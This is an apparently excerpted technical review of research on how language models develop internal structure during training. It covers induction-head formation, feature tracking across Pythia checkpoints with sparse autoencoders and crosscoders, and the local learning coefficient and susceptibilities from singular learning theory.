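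Snapshots of an ordinary training run wouldn't have revealed this. In the example, if we replace b and c with 1 in each snapshot, the output is simply a, which still shows a long wait and a rapid rise because a grew alongside weak versions of b and c. Replacing b and c from the start of training shows that this abruptness isn't inherent to a. The researchers made the same comparison in their transformer, where copying looked abrupt in the snapshots but was smooth under clamping.

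The progress measures used to study grokking can include a causal test of the network at each point in training, but a series of such tests doesn't show that one part caused another to form. Clamping a part during training does test this, because it changes the gradients that the remaining parts receive.

The method is limited because it provides a perfect component from the first step, which ordinary training never does. Clamping the first layer also made the task a little easier by separating vectors that the network would normally have added together. Installing finished weights in the first layer instead wasn't enough. The second layer learned much faster if those weights came from a run with the same seed as the second layer, because the directions in which the first layer writes its marks depend on the starting weights.

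### The circuit forms from the output backwards

The parts don't begin to form at the same time. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated sequences of characters that mostly followed the pair statistics of Shakespeare's text. But each sequence also had a few trigger characters, each always followed by the same character, which was chosen separately for each sequence. A network could predict most pairs from memory, but it needed the earlier context to predict what followed a trigger.

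Their transformers learned the general pair statistics first and the induction head more slowly. To see how the head formed, the researchers simplified the network so that only three matrices had to learn the circuit, one for each of its parts. Such a matrix can store links between tokens as

W = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼuᵢᵀ

where uᵢ is the input vector for token i and vⱼ is the output vector for token j. If the input vectors are nearly perpendicular, multiplying W by uᵢ gives roughly the sum of the output vectors linked to i, each weighted by αᵢⱼ. In the simplest case, a gradient step strengthens a link in proportion to how often j was the right answer for i, minus how often the network predicted it.

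When the researchers froze the copying matrix for the first 300 iterations, the two attention matrices learned nothing. But the copying matrix learned the right links even while attention was still spread almost evenly over the sequence.

The four-token example suggests why. With equal attention to every position, copying raises the scores of "Pell", "wick" and "and" together. This prediction is poor but better than giving every token in the vocabulary the same score, so copying has a gradient from the start. Once copying works, more attention to "wick" improves the prediction, which gives the matching step a gradient. Crude versions of the marks it needs already exist, because a first-layer head with even attention gives each position an average of the tokens so far, including the previous one. Focusing that head on the previous token then makes the match more precise.

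Bietti and colleagues prove that three idealised gradient steps in this order, one per matrix, can produce the circuit in a simplified setting with unlimited data. In their experiments, the order of the two attention steps mattered less, and training both attention matrices together worked better than training either first. Still, the circuit forms in roughly the reverse of the order it runs in. Someone who knew only how the finished heads interact might have guessed that the previous-token head formed first.

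Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reached a similar order in a classification task. The context contains N items, each followed by its label, and the network must label one more item. Reddy reduced the circuit to three strengths: p for attending to the previous token, m for matching and c for turning the copied label into an answer. The attention to the right label is then

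eʸ/(eʸ + 2N), with y = m · eᵖ/(eᵖ + N)

If all three strengths start at zero, the gradient for m is proportional to c, and the gradient for p is proportional to c times m. Only c can start growing immediately. With M possible labels, its initial gradient has a size of

(M − N)/(M(2N + 1))

which is about 0.044 for 32 labels and 8 items. As c grows, the network slowly learns to pick one of the labels in the context, which can raise its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. This makes matching useful, and m and p then grow quickly. Because p sits inside one exponential and m inside another, small increases in each soon have a large effect on the loss.

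The formula also predicts that the initial gradient for c is zero if every sequence contains all the possible labels, because M then equals N. Picking a label from the context is then no better than picking one at random. When Reddy trained networks on such sequences, only two of six runs reached the induction solution, and the others ended at a worse one. So the crude strategy of picking a label from the context helped the induction solution form, even though the finished network no longer needs it.

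*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also supports describing the process with so few quantities. It reduces the training of a transformer on a synthetic task to 19 parameters, three of which grow large and together form an induction head. Training only those three produced very similar dynamics, though the head formed slightly earlier.

### Copying or memorising

In Reddy's main task, the network could also succeed by memorising the label of each class, without using the context. Whichever method forms first reduces the errors that would have driven the other. Several properties of the data affect this race:

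- A larger number of classes favours in-context learning, because it slows memorisation. So does greater variation within each class.
- Burstiness, the tendency of a rare item to appear several times in one sequence, favours in-context learning by providing more examples to copy from.
- If an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words, the network can learn both methods. It memorises the common classes, while the many rare ones leave enough error to drive in-context learning. With a much steeper distribution, the rare classes contribute too little to the loss.

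Chan and colleagues found these effects in a 12-layer transformer in 2022. Natural language has many rare words that cluster in particular documents, so it provides good conditions for the circuit.

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, having more classes delayed the induction head, which looks like the opposite effect. But their labels changed at random, so the network couldn't memorise them instead of forming an induction head, and more classes only made matching harder. Adding labels also delayed the head, but by making copying harder. Clamping let the researchers distinguish these two delays, which look much the same in the overall loss.

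In 2023, Singh and others found that in-context learning emerged and then faded in some transformers when training continued for long enough. This is the reverse of grokking, because memorisation replaces a general method. Reddy didn't see this fading in smaller networks, and suggests that larger ones may slowly memorise a limited set of training data.

*Strategy Coopetition explains the emergence and transience of in-context learning*, by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, examines why in-context learning would emerge and then fade. The word "coopetition" combines cooperation and competition. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) mentions evidence that a network can reuse induction heads in competing strategies over the course of training. If so, a network could lose in-context learning but keep its induction heads.

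Ordinary text may be less prone to this because it keeps introducing names and phrases that a model can't have memorised. In Olsson's language models, the in-context learning score stayed constant after the transition, but the researchers warn that the mechanism behind a constant score could still change.

### Larger and more recent models

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that a simple equation using batch size and context length predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. This could explain why Olsson's small and full-scale models formed them in the same window. Those models all had contexts of 8,192 tokens and, early in training, processed about a million tokens per step. We therefore shouldn't expect every language model to form induction heads at 2.5 billion tokens.

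The same work finds that whether induction heads form depends largely on how often pairs of tokens repeat in the data and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second. For example, "Pell" reliably predicts "wick", while "the" recurs constantly but with different words after it. Frequent and reliable repetition was enough for the heads to form, and other properties of the data mattered mainly in borderline cases.

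Researchers can also alter the training signal directly. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes an experiment on a 3-million-parameter language model in which changing the weight of some tokens in the loss could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads. The paper's own method, HAPAX, masks part of the loss to discourage copying throughout training, in models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. This lets researchers study more abstract in-context learning while copying is suppressed. Such an experiment bears on the main uncertainty about large models, which is how much of their in-context learning depends on induction heads.

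The more detailed claims, about three interacting parts and the order in which they form, still rest mainly on tiny networks and artificial data. A standard training run by Singh and colleagues took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. The researchers argue that clamping could take little enough computation to use on larger models, because the isolated parts learn in fewer steps than the whole circuit. But a researcher has to know what the parts are before supplying them, and has to be able to train the model. Companies don't disclose the training data for many large models, so outsiders can at best study saved checkpoints.

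## What do snapshots of a language model in training show about its features?

Researchers can follow a circuit they already understand in a toy network, but they rarely know in advance which features to follow in a language model. They therefore extract features from saved checkpoints and try to trace each one through training. Most of this work uses Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 public checkpoints per size, from step 0 to step 143,000. Each step processes about 2.1 million tokens, so step 1,000 comes after about 2.1 billion tokens and the final step after about 300 billion.

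### Training a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activation vector x and calculates how active each feature in its dictionary is:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

It then rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here eᵢ is the feature's encoder vector, and dᵢ is its decoder vector, which researchers usually treat as the feature's direction. A common version keeps each dᵢ at length 1 and minimises

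‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

averaged over many tokens. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises activity. The second term is why training tends to describe the two-neuron vector (1, 1) with a single diagonal feature. With λ = 0.1, one feature along each axis costs 0.2 in activity, while the diagonal feature costs 0.14.

The loss for a sparse autoencoder with thousands of features has many local minima, and the random seed affects which one training reaches. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the same activations of Pythia-160M, changing only the seed. They paired features one to one across the two dictionaries, making the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same partner with a cosine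 of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42 percent of features were shared. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

This makes it risky to train a separate dictionary for each checkpoint and compare the results. More than half the features may fail to match even if the model hasn't changed. A feature that has persisted may also fail to match because its direction has rotated.

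### One dictionary for all the checkpoints

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoid the matching problem with a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for many checkpoints at once. They run the same text through every checkpoint and combine the results into a single activation for each feature:

fᵢ = σ(Σₜ eᵢᵗ · xᵗ + bᵢ)

Here xᵗ is the activation vector at checkpoint t, and σ sets weak values to zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds each checkpoint's vector separately:

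x̂ᵗ = bᵗ + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢᵗ

All the checkpoints share fᵢ, so feature i responds to essentially the same text at each one. But each checkpoint has its own decoder vector dᵢᵗ. The vector's direction shows how that checkpoint represents the feature, and its length shows how strongly.

The length is informative because the crosscoder pays a penalty on fᵢ‖dᵢᵗ‖ at every checkpoint. Suppose fᵢ is 1 when the feature is active, and the model's activation then has a component of size s in the feature's direction. With a simple penalty, the best length n minimises

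(s − n)² + λn

which gives n = s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a component of 1 gives a length of 0.9, but a component of 0.05 gives zero. A length of zero can therefore mean that a feature is weak rather than absent. (The penalty Ge and colleagues used is more complicated, and their inactive features keep a small positive length.)

The researchers checked the decoder vector lengths by training linear classifiers on each checkpoint's activations to predict when a feature would be active. The classifiers' errors were smaller at checkpoints where the feature's decoder vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and length. This is good evidence that the length tracks how easily a linear classifier can recover the feature.

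### Many features begin near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues applied the method to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, mainly in one middle layer of each. Some features were present in the random starting weights, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and reached their greatest length at various later times. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000, so these features could have begun forming several hundred steps earlier or later.

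Most features lasted once they formed. A typical feature was present in over 60 percent of the 32 checkpoints. Even one that appears at step 1,000 and never disappears is present in only 21 of them, or 66 percent.

More complex features tended to peak later. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The correlation between rating and peak time was 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000 in the larger model. Induction features, which respond when a pair of tokens begins to repeat, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

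Ge and colleagues consider this order consistent with induction heads depending on previous-token heads. But the induction features appeared after 21 to 210 billion tokens, much later than induction heads appeared in another study. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000, in most Pythia models they studied. Both results may be right, because the feature search used a strict rule and examined one layer of a larger model. Evidently, though, the appearance of an induction feature doesn't show when copying starts.

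### A statistical phase and a feature-learning phase

The loss falls quickly before step 1,000, even though few features seem to form in that time. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model first learns how common each token is and which token tends to follow which, such as "York" after "New". They compared the model's predictions with these frequencies in a sample of 10 million tokens. The differences for single tokens and for pairs both shrank rapidly early in training, while the loss approached the lowest value a model could reach with only this knowledge. They call this early period the statistical learning phase and the later period the feature learning phase.

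They also calculated how much of a dimension each feature had to itself, using Elhage's measure from the toy models. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70 percent of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. They interpret this as the model compressing old features to make room for new ones.

It is well supported that the model fits token frequencies early in training, but less certain that it learns no features during this phase. A crosscoder is trained to find features that are active on few tokens, so it could miss a direction that is active on most of them. Deep linear networks learn dense hidden directions of this kind. By the learning theorists' definition, any substantial change in the hidden activations during this phase would count as feature learning.

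The decoder vectors of newly formed features were nearly perpendicular to their counterparts from before step 1,000. Ge and colleagues describe this as a drastic change of direction, but it doesn't show that an existing feature suddenly turned. Before a feature forms, its decoder vector is short and may point almost anywhere, and unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular.

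### Linking features to performance

To find out whether the features affect what the model can do, Ge and colleagues used tasks such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The teachers near the desk". They estimated a feature's contribution as

(fᵢ on the original text − fᵢ on the altered text) × ∂m/∂fᵢ

where the altered text has a singular subject, and m is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. If a plural feature has activation 3 on "teachers" and 0 on "teacher", and each unit raises m by 0.4, its contribution is 1.2. They averaged the slope over ten points between the two activations, because it can change along the way.

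Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark phrases such as "near the desk". Three of these phrase features each contributed most at a different time in training. Removing a few dozen of the most important features severely damaged performance on the tasks, and keeping only a few dozen usually restored it. An exception was completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", where the model needed the top features but keeping only those was not enough to restore performance.

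These ablations show that the model uses the features at the checkpoints tested, but not that the features formed because they helped with verbs. A plural-noun feature could reduce the loss on many other kinds of text, which could also explain why it formed.

### Gradual formation and drift

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) train a separate dictionary for each checkpoint but start each one after the first from the previous checkpoint's finished dictionary. With this method, called SAE-Track, these later dictionaries each need at most a twentieth as much training data. They applied it to three Pythia models and two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

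To measure how a feature forms, they take the texts that activate it most strongly at the final checkpoint, typically 25 of them. They then go back to each earlier checkpoint t and calculate

M(t) = average similarity of the activations on those texts − average similarity on random texts

If the averages are 0.6 and 0.2, M is 0.4. For a feature that responds to one token, such as "century", M is high from the start, because even a random network receives the same input vector each time the token occurs. For a feature that responds to a concept, such as user authentication in both prose and code, M typically starts low and rises gradually. This measure uses only the final dictionary, and only to choose the texts, so errors in earlier dictionaries can't affect it. But it can't detect a feature that formed midway through training and later disappeared.

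Xu and colleagues also compared each feature's earlier directions with its final one. The directions kept drifting after the features' meanings had settled, and became stable only late in training. This is possible because a representation can rotate without changing the model's output. Some of the drift might also come from retraining the dictionary. The researchers judged meanings by reading examples, which is subjective.

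Drift is a serious problem when a dictionary trained on the final checkpoint is applied to earlier ones. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, used exam questions to train a dictionary of 512 features on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B, then applied it to 25 checkpoints. Fewer than 3 percent of the concepts they tracked were active in the first 1,000 steps, compared with over 99 percent at the end. The share fell by 31.8 percentage points from step 20,000 to step 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps.

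They suggest that the fall could reflect a reorganisation of the features. It could also mean that the dictionary's directions did not match those of the features. If a feature has rotated by 60 degrees, a fixed encoder vector picks up only half its strength. This dictionary also keeps only the strongest feature for each question, so a small change can replace one feature with another. The results therefore show when a concept becomes recognisable in its final form, which may be long after the model first represents it.

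Sawmya and colleagues found an even larger jump between model sizes, from under 5 percent of concepts in Pythia-160M to about 95 percent in Pythia-410M. To compare models, they rotated each one's activations to match those of the 12-billion-parameter model. One measure of how well this alignment worked also rose sharply at 410 million parameters, so the jump may partly reflect better alignment. In the largest model, features from the earliest layers faded in the middle layers and partly returned near the output. The researchers say their work is primarily descriptive and do not explain what causes these patterns.

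### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth loss curve

Kunin's group had suggested that a smooth loss curve might be the sum of many small steps. Ge and colleagues found both abrupt and gradual features, which only partly supports this. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such steps in the loss itself, without a dictionary of features. If 100 skills each suddenly reduce the loss by 1 on a different 1 percent of tokens, and do so at different times, the average loss falls by only 0.01 each time.

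Their method, called POLCA, divides changes in the loss both by example and by direction in weight space. Suppose training changes the weights by Δθ. The part of the change in one example's loss due to movement along direction b is approximately

(b · ∇L)(b · Δθ)

plus a correction for curvature. They choose directions in which the loss curves most strongly at successive checkpoints, then group examples whose losses change at similar times along a direction.

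One test of POLCA used a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well but didn't isolate carrying, as when 7 + 5 adds 1 to the next column. In the best of these groups, 51 percent of the examples involved a carry, compared with 97 percent in POLCA's best group. POLCA groups the examples separately for each of many directions, so it has more chances to produce a group made up almost entirely of carries. Even so, the second direction alone yielded a group with 90 percent carries, which suggests that the method found a real pattern.

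Along these directions, 35.5 percent of the groups had their fastest acceleration after the overall loss had flattened. Some of these groups may have changed gradually, because the formula finds a point of fastest acceleration even in a gradual curve. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups included grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Both models were very small. The arithmetic experiment measured the loss every 20 steps, whereas Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a short transition could easily fall between them.

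### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits, rather than dictionary features, through training. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four simple tasks, including the one about Mary and John. In the circuit for that task, some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to steer the attention of "name-mover" heads away from it, and the name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

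The heads didn't keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences such as days of the week lost that function as another head gained it.

The researchers tested whether the algorithm had changed too by ablating the heads responsible for each step. They divided the effect on the output by the effect of ablating every component that could influence the same later step. These shares were generally above 50 percent and stayed stable across checkpoints, with no sharp shifts when heads changed roles. This is good evidence that an algorithm can stay the same while the components that carry it out change. But the algorithm came from only one task, and more complex tasks may allow more varied solutions.

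Dictionary features can also seem to disappear while their function continues. Ge and colleagues found three features for long repeated passages, each present during a different period of training. After step 2,000, each checkpoint had almost exactly one such feature, but larger dictionaries used more entries to represent this function over the course of training. A feature that seems to vanish in one dictionary might therefore persist in a smaller one.

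### Controls for seeds and random networks

A crosscoder matches features across checkpoints, but another crosscoder might not find the same features. Ge and colleagues report similar timing in most middle layers of Pythia-160M and in the larger model, which makes the general onset near step 1,000 more credible. They don't report repeating the analysis with crosscoders trained from other random seeds. The most useful control for the histories of individual features would be to train several crosscoders with different seeds and keep only the features that recur with similar timing.

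Even this would miss some meaningful features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries, about 35 percent of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight, and some of these had clear meanings. They regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the model's features. Dictionaries agreed more across seeds when they used an activity penalty similar to Xu and colleagues' than when they kept a fixed number of features active.

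SAE-Track starts each dictionary from the previous one, which keeps the features aligned but could also make them look more continuous than they are. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about another study that matched features between layers using dictionaries that all started from the same seed. Xu and colleagues also ran SAE-Track backwards from the final checkpoint and found similar patterns of formation and drift. This makes it unlikely that the direction of tracking produced the result, but both runs still started each dictionary from the one trained before it.

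Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can also find interpretable features in transformers with random weights, so the fact that a feature is interpretable isn't evidence that training produced it. The natural control is to analyze the untrained network too, as both Ge's and Xu's groups did. In Pythia-160M, most features in the two earliest layers were already present at step 0. Features that are absent at step 0 and appear later are much more likely to have formed during training. Sawmya's step-0 result is a weaker control, because a dictionary trained on the final model may miss features that one trained on the random network would find.

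These controls all concern the dictionary, but the language model's random seed could also affect the timelines. Most of the timelines follow one training run for each model size. The GPT-2 collection that Xu and colleagues used includes five runs of each size, but they report results for only one run per size. Comparing all five would help distinguish patterns that recur across runs from those specific to a single run.

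### From dates to causes

With these controls, a timeline can show that we can't detect a feature with a particular readout at one checkpoint but can at the next. It can also rule out some explanations. For instance, if a skill appears before a feature, that feature can't be what first made the skill possible. Previous-token features appear before induction features, but this order doesn't show that the earlier features helped the later ones form. Previous-token features might appear first because they are useful on more of the training text.

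Tigges and colleagues found that models of very different sizes learned the tasks after similar numbers of tokens. They suggest that models may learn the most frequently useful skills first, which would explain the similar timing because all the Pythia models saw the same data. But those models also share an architecture and a training set-up, so the checkpoints can't separate these influences. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should vary the conditions of training as well as follow it step by step. Researchers could test the frequency explanation by training otherwise identical models on text in which a pattern is rarer and checking whether its feature appears later.

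## Can the shape of the loss reveal when structure forms?

Researchers usually need a known circuit or a dictionary to follow a feature through training. In developmental interpretability, they instead study the shape of the loss around the network's current weights, which could show that something has formed before anyone knows what it is. They apply singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's account of Bayesian learning in models where many settings of the weights give the same outputs. The research organisation Timaeus has done much of this work.

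### The local learning coefficient

The theory's central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights near a minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to

ε^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor.

Suppose there is one weight, w, and the loss is w². The loss stays below ε while w is between −√ε and √ε, a range of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first range by a factor of 100 but the second by only 10. The second minimum is flatter, so the weight can move further from it with little increase in loss. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

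Networks have many flat directions because weights can compensate for each other. If a network's output is aw and its target is 1, every point on the curve aw = 1 has zero loss. Only movement away from the curve raises the loss, so λ is 1/2 even though there are two weights.

The second derivative can't capture all of this, because it is zero both at the minimum of w⁴ and for a weight with no effect. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes this point in more general terms. Researchers also treat λ as a measure of complexity, because each time we halve ε, we need λ more bits to specify the weights.

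### Estimating λ by sampling

Nobody can calculate these volumes directly for a network with millions of weights. The usual estimator, from Edmund Lau and colleagues, samples weights near the trained ones, w*, and measures how much the loss rises:

λ̂ = nβ (average of L(w) − L(w*))

The average is over weights drawn with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

Here n is the number of examples, β sets how strongly the sampling favours a low loss, and γ keeps the samples close to w*. Researchers draw the samples by starting at w* and taking small gradient steps with random noise added to each, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Near a flat minimum, the noise can move the weights a long way without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low.

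We can check the formula on the two examples. If we ignore γ and write N for nβ, the samples have an average loss of 1/(2N) when the loss is w² and 1/(4N) when it is w⁴. Multiplying by N gives the expected values, 1/2 and 1/4.

### Why a Bayesian learner changes suddenly

Bayesian learning produces a probability distribution over all possible weights, called the posterior, instead of a single setting. A region of weights can have a high probability because its best weights fit the data well, or because it contains a large volume of weights that fit almost as well. Watanabe's free energy formula combines the two:

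F ≈ nL + λ ln n

L is the lowest loss in the region, and the region with the lowest F is the most probable.

Compare a simple solution with L = 0.11 and λ = 2 to a complex one with L = 0.10 and λ = 10. With 1,000 examples, F is about 124 for the simple solution and 169 for the complex one, so almost all the probability is on the simple one. The two are equally probable when

0.01n = 8 ln n

which gives n of about 7,100. At 7,000 examples, the simple solution is still about twice as probable as the complex one. At 8,000, the complex one is over 3,000 times as probable. Neither solution has changed, but the posterior has moved from one to the other over a narrow range of n. This is a Bayesian phase transition. (The formula omits smaller terms that can shift the exact value of n.)

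### Does gradient descent make the same transitions?

The main objection to applying this theory to neural networks is that it describes a posterior over weights, while gradient descent follows a single setting of the weights. The free energy formula also compares solutions regardless of the distance between them, but gradient descent has to follow a path from one to another. And n is the number of examples, whereas a network can change suddenly during training while its dataset stays the same.

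Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared both kinds of learning in a toy model with six features, two hidden dimensions and one active feature at a time. Five of the features can form a pentagon that leaves out the sixth, with a loss of 0.069 and λ = 7, or all six can form a hexagon, with a loss of 0.048 and λ = 8.5. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because it fixes three more numbers, namely the sixth feature's bias and the two coordinates of its vector.

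The free energy formula predicted that the posterior would move from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. In samples from the posterior, the change came between 600 and 700. This is impressive evidence for the Bayesian theory, because the theory predicted both arrangements and roughly where the change between them would occur.

They then trained the network by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples. The loss had plateaus near arrangements from the same family of polygons, and the estimated λ rose as the loss fell. They saw runs move between variants of a square, or from a square to a pentagon, but never from the pentagon to the hexagon. For one set of runs, they chose starting weights near a square to make transitions easier to see, so those runs are weak evidence of how common such transitions are from ordinary starting weights.

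Chen and colleagues propose that whenever gradient descent moves between two arrangements, the posterior also moves between them at some number of examples. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It allows for Bayesian transitions that gradient descent never makes, perhaps because a region of high loss separates the two arrangements. For two of the transitions they observed, they couldn't tell whether a Bayesian counterpart existed.

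The polygons' appearance in both kinds of learning gives the hypothesis only limited support. The gradient is zero at each of these arrangements, so gradient descent would slow down near them even if the Bayesian theory did not apply to training. The theory can help identify where training might pause, but it doesn't predict which transition will come next or how many steps it will take.

### Stages in small transformers

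Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of a language model with 3 million parameters, two attention layers and no MLPs. They smoothed the curve and treated each plateau in λ as a boundary between two stages. By analogy with Bayesian learning, they expected changes in λ to accompany changes in the network, but the theory didn't predict what those changes would be. After dividing training into five stages, they looked for what had happened in each:

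- Up to step 900, the model learned which token tends to follow which.
- Up to step 6,500, it learned common longer sequences and began to use token positions.
- Up to step 8,500, previous-token heads developed.
- Up to step 17,000, induction heads formed and in-context learning improved.
- In the rest of training, they found no significant change.

The match with induction heads is encouraging because the calculation of λ used no information about them, and runs with other seeds had similar stages. However, the researchers looked for explanations after they had found the boundaries, and a network is likely to change in some measurable way during any long stretch of training. They also identified the boundaries from the smoothed λ curve of a completed run, so the study doesn't show that λ can predict a transition in advance.

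A boundary also doesn't mark when a circuit begins to form. The heads that later made up the induction circuit started to read from and write to shared directions during the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs had measurably changed.

The researchers also studied a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learned to do linear regression from examples in its prompt. It first learned to predict zero every time, then to use the examples. In the next two stages, its predictions for unusually large inputs got worse and λ fell. Many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero during these stages, which made the output insensitive to other weights and could explain part of the fall in λ. Measures based on the second derivative didn't show clear boundaries between this network's stages, which suggests that λ provides information these measures don't.

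In the language model, λ also fell as the previous-token heads developed. A typical Bayesian transition lowers the loss and raises λ, so these falls are a problem for the theory. Lowering λ while the loss stays constant would reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full explanation is still missing. Although they write in their title that the shape of the loss "drives" development, they leave establishing a causal connection to future work.

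### Following individual attention heads

If sampling changes only one head's weights, the same method gives a λ for that head. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) calculated this λ for all 16 heads of the small language model. They also sorted the heads by behaviour into types such as induction heads and previous-token heads. When an algorithm grouped the heads by the shape of their λ curves over training, the groups matched these types. In the second layer, heads that had memorised many common token sequences ended with a higher λ than heads that followed a simple rule such as induction.

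This match shows that heads with different functions develop differently, but the labels came from studying the heads' behaviour. The tests on computer code were more demanding because Wang and colleagues made their predictions before running them. They expected the induction heads to have a higher λ when they measured the loss on code, because code often repeats variable names and syntax. They expected a lower λ for heads that had memorised sequences uncommon in code, and both predictions were correct.

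The two induction heads had nearly the same λ on ordinary training text, but one had a clearly higher λ on code. The researchers therefore predicted that this head had specialised in patterns typical of code. When they ablated it, the model's worst-affected predictions tended to involve punctuation and special characters. This supports their hypothesis, although they judged it partly by reading selected examples.

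They caution that nobody knows the true λ of these heads. They trust the estimates to rank heads, but not to give accurate values.

### A simpler solution for sorting lists

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, found another fall in λ, whose cause is easier to see. They trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers. It learned to sort within about a hundred steps, and at first both heads copied numbers from overlapping ranges. Later the heads divided the numbers between them, and λ fell.

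The division reduced the loss on lists like those in training, but not on lists whose numbers were closer together. It also happened without weight decay, so a penalty on large weights wasn't necessary for the simpler solution to form.

The researchers named the stages after inspecting the heads' weight matrices, and λ alone wouldn't have shown that the heads had divided the numbers between them. But tracking the model during training led to a testable hypothesis that the gaps between neighbouring numbers influence how the heads specialise. When the researchers trained on lists with smaller gaps, one head eventually began to suppress copying instead of sharing the work.

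### Susceptibilities

A head's λ shows how tightly the loss constrains its weights, but not which examples are responsible. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with susceptibilities, which measure how a component would respond to a small change in the data distribution.

Suppose we replace a small share h of the original data with data from another source, such as computer code. Let φ be the increase in the overall loss when we change only the component's weights, and ⟨φ⟩ its average over sampled weights. The susceptibility is

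χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0

We can calculate this without sampling again on the new data, because it equals

χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

where L′ is the loss on the new source and L is the loss on the original data. The new source can even be a single token in its context.

Suppose a model is predicting the token "wick" after the second "Pell" in "Pellwick and Pell". Three equally likely changes to an induction head raise the overall loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the loss on "wick" by 0, 0.3 and 0.6. L′ − L then increases by 0, 0.2 and 0.4, so χ is about −0.013. The sign is negative because more examples like this one would make damaging changes to the head less probable, so the average damage ⟨φ⟩ would fall. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the head helps predict the token. If the same changes had made "wick" more probable, χ would be positive, which they interpret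 as a sign that the head suppresses the token.

They measured susceptibilities for the 16 heads on 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and looked for the main patterns of variation. The first pattern was similar across all the heads, seemed to concern the boundaries between words, and accounted for over 95 percent of the variation in each layer. The second accounted for less than 2 percent, but it separated every head in the induction circuit from all the others. It did so in four models trained with different seeds.

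The pattern is faint but consistent enough that it is hard to dismiss as chance. Researchers already knew which heads belonged to the circuit, so the result shows only that susceptibilities can recover a known structure, which is easier than recognising an unknown one.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used the method to look for new structure during training. They drew maps in which each point is a token in its context, with tokens of similar susceptibilities close together. At step 900, the maps showed little separation between types of token. As the induction circuit formed, tokens that completed repeated patterns moved away from the rest.

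Some tokens made up of spaces, line breaks or tabs also left the main group between steps 900 and 9,000, and eventually formed what the researchers call a "spacing fin", which they connect with counting these tokens. Earlier studies of the same model hadn't noticed the fin, so it is a better example of discovery than the induction circuit. Its importance may be partly specific to this model, whose tokeniser often treats a space as a separate token. Maps of this kind can distort distances and densities, but the average susceptibilities for each type of token changed over the same period, and the other three seeds produced similar maps.

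### Larger models

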